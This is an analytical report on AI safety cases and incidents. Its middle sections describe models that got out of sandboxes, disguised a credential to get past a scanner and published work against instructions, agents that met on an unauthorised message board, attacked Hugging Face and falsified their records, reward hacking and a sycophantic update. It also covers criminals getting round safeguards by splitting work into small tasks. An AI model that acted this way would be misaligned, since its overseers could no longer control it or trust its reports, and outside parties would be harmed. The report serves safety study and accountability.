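This study does not independently confirm the review, because Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield co-wrote both and the team began with the review's list of doubts. RobotCorp had no real engineers, robots or accident records. Readers can still easily check the two main obstacles without trusting the team, because a customer does not acquire Google's oversight and $10 million is much less than $1 billion.

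### A finished model at release

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, which is also relevant to reuse. They compare AI with aviation, where engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development rather than because it didn't crash in a test.

For an AI model, those earlier decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Later decisions would include what to monitor after release and when to withdraw the model. If the safety case is kept up to date through all these decisions, the company has a natural place to record a new use, whereas a case written only for the release decision may stay unchanged while customers connect new tools.

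Some AI researchers already understand safety cases in the narrower way. The York group cites a paper by Bowen and colleagues, who took the British military standard to mean that a developer can stop testing after making one compelling case. But military safety assurance continues until the equipment leaves service.

Developers can reply that these are early sketches, written to find out what an AI safety case might look like, and that critics should not judge them as finished engineering documents. This reply has some merit, since DeepMind's framework calls its approach to models with unintended goals exploratory, and the outside reviewers could not determine whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had meant it only as research. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarises the model's tests and limits, cites the case. If DeepMind relied on the case when it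 released the model, the defence is much weaker.

The York group also responds to the more general defence that AI is new. AI developers cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other industries to justify using them. The group argues that developers cannot rely on that record if they leave out the methods those industries use. This is a good reply, although Habli, one of the York critics, has conceded that the record is not conclusive.

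The York group's own example is also a sketch, with evidence taken from published research on various systems. That evidence covers development, release and monitoring, but the top claim concerns only catastrophic harm. Following a model through its life would help a company notice a change of use, but wouldn't by itself extend the argument to smaller harms.

### What can reviewers learn from a document?

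Outside reviewers can show that a conclusion does not follow from the published evidence, and other readers can check their reasoning. Showing that a model is dangerous would take more than the published document. The six reviewers did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they presented their counter-arguments as reasons to doubt DeepMind's conclusion, not as predictions of disaster.

The reviewers also had no access to a detailed description of DeepMind's internal uses and safeguards, and they were careful not to claim that none exists. DeepMind may have one and may have had good commercial or security reasons to withhold it. The review is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can rely on the case than of how safely DeepMind uses its models.

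The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to use, an approach Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias. They also treated the document as support for a real decision to put a model into use, though it might have been only a research paper. Both choices make a long list of faults more likely, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how bad the case was. The doubts about oversight and the tests deserve the most weight, because better wording would not remove them.

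The reviewers, especially those with experience of AI and safety engineering, had many of their main doubts within the first week of reading. If they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing descriptions before doing months of further work. Access to the system would also have let them repeat tests, read records of its work, and check whether the promised oversight took place. The reviewers say that METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports involved more contact of this kind with the developer.

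One review also can't show how common these faults are. The team could examine DeepMind's case because DeepMind had published it in unusual detail. A company that publishes a vague case, or none, gives reviewers much less to criticise. The six reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage others from publishing.

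## Which uses did AI developers fail to anticipate in testing and internal work?

In 2026, AI models at several companies ignored instructions or broke into computers during safety tests, training and internal work. Developers had focused most of their safety arguments on release. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covered models the company had deployed externally, but covered those it used internally only "in some cases". Companies generally treated testing as a source of evidence for a safety case and seldom considered that testing needed its own.

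### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While some of its staff were using the model under monitoring, the model began to behave in ways that the company's tests, which were made for shorter tasks, had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often looked for a way around it.

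In one internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task from a public contest. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment it ran in, then published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

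On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers, and it disguised a credential after a scanner blocked its first attempt. Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps over hours or days that each look acceptable but together lead to something the user would never approve. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. A longer task also gave the model more chances to find a gap in the controls. Duration was one of the unstated assumptions in the invented pathogen test as well.

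OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command did nothing only because it timed out, so its low severity rating reflects luck.

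OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. It concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. OpenAI published these findings on 20 July, the day its security staff linked an attack on another company to agents in one of its own tests. That test ran without the new safeguards, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

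### The test that became an attack

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a more restricted form. Most of the damage came from agents running on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

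For these tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, since they would have hidden what the models could do. A strict inability argument requires this. But the agents also lacked two other protections that OpenAI uses in its products: standing instructions to stay within bounds and automatic review of risky actions. Unlike the filters, an alarm for agents leaving the sandbox would hardly affect the measurement. Without these protections, safety depended largely on the sandbox.

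Signs of trouble appeared two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw part of this at the time. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

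Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after investigating another alert.

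OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. It let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

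OpenAI had also assumed that the agents could do the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find a proper solution looked for a way to cheat, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that would prove success, but held back because they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained the codes. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so they could get past the check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never added such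 a check. If this account is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so numerous and long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They say the agents were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. The two reports are also not fully independent, because OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, supplied the data and could remove confidential material. Neither problem casts much doubt on the scale of the attack, which OpenAI had strong reason to play down.

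### The same assumption at other companies

According to the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge. Like OpenAI, these companies relied on test environments that failed to contain their AI.

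Four large developers with separate engineering teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake through individual carelessness alone. But Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI has had the most known incidents, about a dozen, and quote the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks the trouble is partly specific to OpenAI and its poor security. Both explanations can be true, since a shared assumption does the most damage where other protections are weakest.

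### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned work. It calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

That explanation is reasonable for May but much weaker for July. By then OpenAI had seen its agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the message board's significance, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to faster action. Frenkel and colleagues report that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous,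 but the reporters saw messages that support their account.

People outside the company had also measured the necessary skills. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews what experts already knew. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and a rival Anthropic model could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a firm that tests AI hacking skills, had found that Sol discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software while attempting its test. The Institute had also accidentally given a model an impossible challenge, and the model triggered a security alert when it tried to get into the computers running the test.

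Epoch AI published its review two days after OpenAI identified its agents, when the relevant warnings were easy to pick out, but the measurements themselves were made before the attack. Epoch AI also grants that the exact course of events would have been hard to predict, though nobody needed to predict it to protect the test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out whether its models could break into computer systems, so until it had the results, it had no good grounds for assuming that they could not break out of the system they were running in.

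Security specialists therefore tend to see an ordinary lapse. *An AI Security Facepalm*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, criticises OpenAI for trusting the sandbox while pushing its models to overcome obstacles. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter generally sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, partly agrees. It argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this attack, but doubts that standard computer security will be enough as agents improve. It also admits that it had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This admission of a similar mistake makes its criticism more persuasive.

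Alignment researchers, who study how to get a model to pursue what its developers intend, are more troubled that the agents tried at all. Many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked contained falsified passages, all of them small. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

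OpenAI's own findings support this concern. Models are rewarded in training when they succeed, and some agents had earned rewards by cheating. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to access it and copied it. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during training runs that led to the research model, so the company had been unknowingly strengthening the habit that caused the trouble in July.

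Training helps to explain why the agents tried to cheat, weak security explains why they succeeded, and the assumption that a test is only a measurement helps to explain why OpenAI did not deal with either problem in time. Security probably mattered most in July, since OpenAI had already caught its agents breaking out and could have kept the tests closed until it had better protection. Alignment may matter more for later models, because stronger agents will probe whatever barriers replace the old ones.

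OpenAI's main reassurance is that, in preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they had the instructions and software that surround its products. That is a large effect, but there were many agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold cut from 700 attackers would leave seven, and even a few could matter, because in July a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 eventually used.

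### A safety case for training

In August OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused some training for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to tests and training that involve tools. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

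In September, an agent in training got through a gap in the internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models earn rewards. Before starting or continuing such a run on one of OpenAI's most advanced models, a team would have to document why the run is safe. OpenAI wants this document to eventually become a full safety case, but for now calls that an "aspirational north star".

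*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Another staff member writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. If somebody later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to begin pausing every run that depends on it. This last rule improves on the four-month time limit in DeepMind's scheming case because it is triggered by a reason for doubt instead of a date.

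The dissent report resembles Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias. How well the report works will depend on who writes it, since a colleague who wants the model finished may find fewer flaws than an outsider would.

Most of the technical requirements correspond closely to something that went wrong before or during the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of these requirements.

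| What went wrong | What the guidelines require |
|---|---|
| Agents received tasks they could not solve as intended | People and AI agents check training tasks for faults |
| A software service gave agents a way out | Testers attack every service that a model could reach |
| Staff let a run continue after an alert | The run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time |
| Agents tried to falsify their records | OpenAI stores transcripts where nobody can alter them |

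Learning from the last accident is sensible as long as the new rules also help with a different one, as the American nuclear industry's FLEX programme does. The checks on software services, like a higher sea wall at Fukushima, mostly protect against a repeat of the same accident. The dissent report and the vetoes are more general, as is OpenAI's new design for its research computers, which allows for an intruder already controlling any one machine or service.

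David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and left in the autumn, called the company's approach to safety reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear plants and busy airports do. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, as People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports. It has done both, although several of the pauses came after an agent had escaped.

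In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the guidelines but worried about their reliance on listing risks. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even when a safeguard blocks it. Under that rule, the command that timed out during OpenAI's replay would have counted.

The guidelines' limited scope is a bigger weakness than their resemblance to the last incident. OpenAI said they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. However, its long-running model caused trouble partly in internal use, and the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation. On its own, a rule about training runs might not have required a safety case for either activity. It could still have helped indirectly, since someone preparing a safety case for the research model's training might have noticed that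 the model was earning rewards by cheating.

OpenAI has since closed part of this gap. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has begun to use safety cases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also monitors all internal use that involves tools, and no longer thinks it responsible to train its most advanced models with live internet access. Each move to a new stage is a change of use, so the reviews give staff a set point at which to check whether the old argument still holds. They are less likely to catch a change within one stage, such as a test that runs for much longer than before.

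OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will first examine training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during use by employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

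Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed industry-wide standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this. It also ties the requirement to a rise in capability, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already break into networks before July. The danger came from running thousands of agents at once, for a long time and with most of the safeguards off, which a company can do without its model passing a new threshold.

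## Does preparing for catastrophe also protect against smaller harms?

Safety frameworks cover a handful of possible disasters that most people who use a chat model will never encounter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) why the frameworks cover so few.

### Why the list is short

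The Forum thinks a framework is most useful for risks with four features. The AI model must add to what people can already do with existing tools, such as search engines. The risk must involve severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Someone must be able to describe a believable route to that harm, even an unlikely one. And the harm might come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. These features point to areas that most frameworks already cover, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack.

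The last feature seems to matter most. A company can fix an ordinary failure and learn from it, but nobody can recall a released pathogen, so the company needs its evidence beforehand. The Forum adds that developers should match their effort to the likelihood and size of each risk. It also thinks countries agree more readily about mass death than about harms that cultures judge differently.

None of this is a claim that tests for catastrophe cover smaller harms. The Forum notes that many developers handle smaller harms under broader policies. People make the lesser-included-case assumption when they take a passed framework test as a sign that a model is safe in general. That inference is valid only if the smaller harm requires the steps that the safeguard blocks and the company can use the safeguard at the smaller scale.

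The Forum also concedes that measuring only added risk has a weakness, which it calls "risk creep". If ten models in a row each raise a risk by 3%, each may pass, but together they raise it by about a third.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday the company started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

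*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing a new version of its model. Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well.

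That trial was a weak check on this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the rewards in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial.

The first validity condition failed here. The problem could arise without an attack, dangerous knowledge or a forbidden request, so even a perfect pathogen test would have missed it. The second condition held because OpenAI could replace one version of the model without closing the service. Its quick recovery supports the Forum's view that companies can handle some harms after release, although users received bad advice for several days before the fix.

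OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

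### Long conversations about suicide

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and offered to help write a note.

That month OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might point someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had prepared for this specific harm by training its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, but it had not made that protection reliable in long conversations.

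In October OpenAI estimated how many people might be affected, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, gives the number of weekly users as more than 800 million, which implies at least these totals:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
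|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing real cases. With 800 million users, wrongly flagging one person in a thousand would produce 800,000 false alarms. The figures count people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause, and many would have been distressed without ChatGPT. But they do indicate how many people the safeguards have to work for. If the safeguards failed one in a thousand of the people in the first row, they would fail 1,200 people in a week.

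Both validity conditions fail in these conversations. A weapons filter is designed to catch a dangerous answer, but a long conversation can do harm through many sympathetic remarks that would each pass the filter. The strongest responses also don't suit these conversations. OpenAI's reviewers can ban an account or inform the police when someone threatens other people, but a ban might cut a suicidal person off from advice to seek help, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

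OpenAI has since added gentler measures. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*. In May 2026 it began letting adults name a friend or relative whom it may alert if it detects a serious concern, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI also changed its testing. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it was still working on better tests for mental distress when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. By October it had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

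In May 2026 OpenAI described short "safety summaries", which carry relevant facts from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), recent updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others.

The company ran these tests itself, using its own definition of a good answer. That definition is hard to settle, and clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

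### Crime below the threshold

In 2025 criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. They threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

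These crimes do serious harm to their victims, but the losses are tiny by the standards of a safety framework. A year later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic described a hacker who sought up to $2.5 million for data stolen in one intrusion. The Forum's range for catastrophic damage starts at $10 billion, which is 4,000 times as much.

The first validity condition largely holds here. An extortionist steals passwords, gets into a network and takes over more accounts, and someone attacking a power grid would do much the same. Safeguards against the larger attack should therefore hinder the smaller one, and some evidence suggests they do. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted cyber operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly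 reduce the ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

This is the best evidence for the lesser included case among deployed AI models, but other explanations are possible. Criminals may have had less access to those models, or found the ordinary ones good enough, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. Lack of interest is less likely, since one hacker unsuccessfully tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

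The second condition failed in the sense that the criminals could commit these smaller crimes using models without the stronger safeguards. Extending those safeguards to every model would hinder some legitimate work because, as the Forum points out, many useful abilities are closely related to dangerous ones. A filter that stops an extortionist may also stop someone testing their own company's defences.

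Some criminals also got around safeguards by splitting their work into small jobs that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards did less well when that user split up the project this way. Someone planning a much larger attack could exploit the same weakness.

### Harms that fit no category

A group in northern Yemen used the same method to get help with missile guidance software. They hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic blocked many but not all of their requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

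A rocket can kill many more people than an extortionist can, but it is neither a weapon of mass destruction nor a cyberattack. When METR surveyed frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic's covered those two dangers and automated AI research. It did not list conventional weapons, although the company's usage policy prohibited weapons development. Anthropic has since developed tests of conventional weapons engineering and added classifiers, programs that recognise and block traffic related to such weapons and powerful explosives.

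Surveillance fits the frameworks even less well. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. At the operator's request, the part that writes reports on any phone number did not require a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models and still works. It is odd to call this a smaller harm, because it reaches far more people than most disasters do. Yet a threshold based on deaths and financial losses might not count it at all.

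Early in 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The framework that METR had listed for xAI covered loss of control and malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. Making sexualised images doesn't require knowledge of pathogens or the ability to break into computer networks, so tests for those abilities are a poor measure of this risk, and the first validity condition fails again.

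A framework can cover this kind of harm. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes child sexual exploitation in its framework, according to METR's survey. xAI's framework doesn't name such a category, so passing its weapons tests was no evidence that Grok would refuse to make the images, though the company may have had other safeguards.

### What monitoring caught

Some protections work for harms of many sizes. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found engaging in malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean malware campaign that the company's systems disrupted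 automatically.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from preparing for catastrophe. Anthropic enforces a usage policy that covers far more than its framework, and its investigators pursue spies and fraudsters as well as people building weapons. Their skills carry over because tracing linked accounts is similar work whatever the users are planning. A ban also suits small cases, since it normally affects one customer. Anthropic built a classifier for extortion attacks of the kind seen in the 2025 case in response to that case, after it had caught the criminals.

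Bans work less well when criminals steal someone else's access. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from an honest customer, and banning that customer would punish a victim. The number of bans also doesn't indicate how many criminals went unnoticed.

Safeguards built for smaller harms might also help prevent catastrophes. So far, OpenAI has said only that it may explore whether methods like its safety summaries could help with biology and cyberattacks. A summary that connects signs of distress in two conversations is similar to what a company would need to recognise a weapons project spread over fifty sessions. Small harms also happen often enough for a company to learn whether a safeguard works, which it cannot safely learn from pandemics. However, people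 hiding a weapons project would try to defeat the summaries in ways that most people in distress would not.

### Would a longer list weaken the main defence?

A company that tries to guard against everything may protect poorly against the worst outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that managing AI risk requires setting priorities. For this study, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they expected dangerous capabilities, weaponisation and competitive dynamics to be the most severe. The first two are close to what frameworks already cover, but no test of a single model can measure competition between developers.

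The possible size of the worst outcome strengthens the argument. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, contrast AI with construction, where even a catastrophic collapse will not kill a billion people. As an illustration, if a model had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a billion deaths, reducing that chance by a tenth would save 10,000 lives on average, more than most work on everyday harms could save.

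A longer list could reduce that protection because the two kinds of work compete for senior managers' time, places in a crowded release schedule and the attention of staff who answer alerts. They compete much less for specialists. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's responses to distress, and few of them would otherwise have tested whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. A sycophancy test also costs little compared with a trial that recruits novices and pays experts to grade their plans. The objection is therefore stronger against giving every harm its own thresholds and emergency procedures than against adding a basic test for each.

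### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations deal with risk, thinks companies keep their lists short partly for less defensible reasons. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a preprint he developed from a draft by Anthropic's Fable 5 model and then rewrote himself, he compares documents that four AI companies published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's framework: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position. He calls a risk that is filtered out an "orphan".

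His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, graded the risk that people would use models to change others' beliefs, from low to critical. In April 2025 the company dropped the category because it did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. OpenAI now counted a harm as severe only if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

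In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to Californian and European law, again covered much of the same risk, this time as "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

The severity filter is the one the Forum openly defends, and Maynard's comparison doesn't show that this defence is wrong. It's also impossible to tell from published documents why a company dropped a risk. Competitive pressure may have influenced OpenAI's decision, but so may a sincere belief that persuasion was better handled elsewhere. Google DeepMind's framework listed harmful manipulation by the time of METR's 2025 survey, so companies don't all filter risks in the same way.

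Maynard's stronger point is that once a company drops a risk from its framework, its remaining work on that risk is discretionary. He accepts that OpenAI's other responses to persuasion were real, but they came with no published thresholds, no advance commitments and no public record of how the company's thinking changed. The GPT-4o update supports his point, since OpenAI had a written principle against sycophancy but no test that could stop the release. The company withdrew that update the same month it dropped persuasion from its framework. The old category might not have helped, because it covered people using a model to influence others, not a model flattering its own user.

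A company could answer much of Maynard's criticism without treating every harm like a pandemic. For each risk outside its framework, it could publish who is responsible, what it tests, and which result would stop a release. This would take some managers' time, and the tests for manipulation are still immature. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and less developed than its work on the other risks.

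## How well do evaluation results carry over to a different use?

A company that adds tests for smaller harms still has to judge how far each result holds outside the test. Researchers can measure this by comparing an AI model's results before and after a change in how people use it. They have done so for several common changes: putting a person between the model and the task, moving from written questions to laboratory work, giving the model tools, training it further, and changing the software around it. Some results shifted by less than one percentage point and others by more than 60, and the result after the change was sometimes more reassuring.

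### Medical advice with and without a patient

In a randomised trial, Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public to judge what was wrong in medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group did not. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers gave them the cases directly. Participants who talked to the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

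In a trial, people who used a language model were worse than the control group at identifying conditions and no better at choosing appropriate care, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated to cover the trial). The participants and the models gave each other incomplete information, and participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions. A test made of complete, well-written cases cannot detect either problem, because its author has already chosen the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that testers should examine the first contact separately, including whether the model asks key questions and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

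Medical training may not close the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with its help. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own. But a trial that small could easily miss a modest improvement.

The Oxford participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs differently. One of the three models was GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing facts, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with them.

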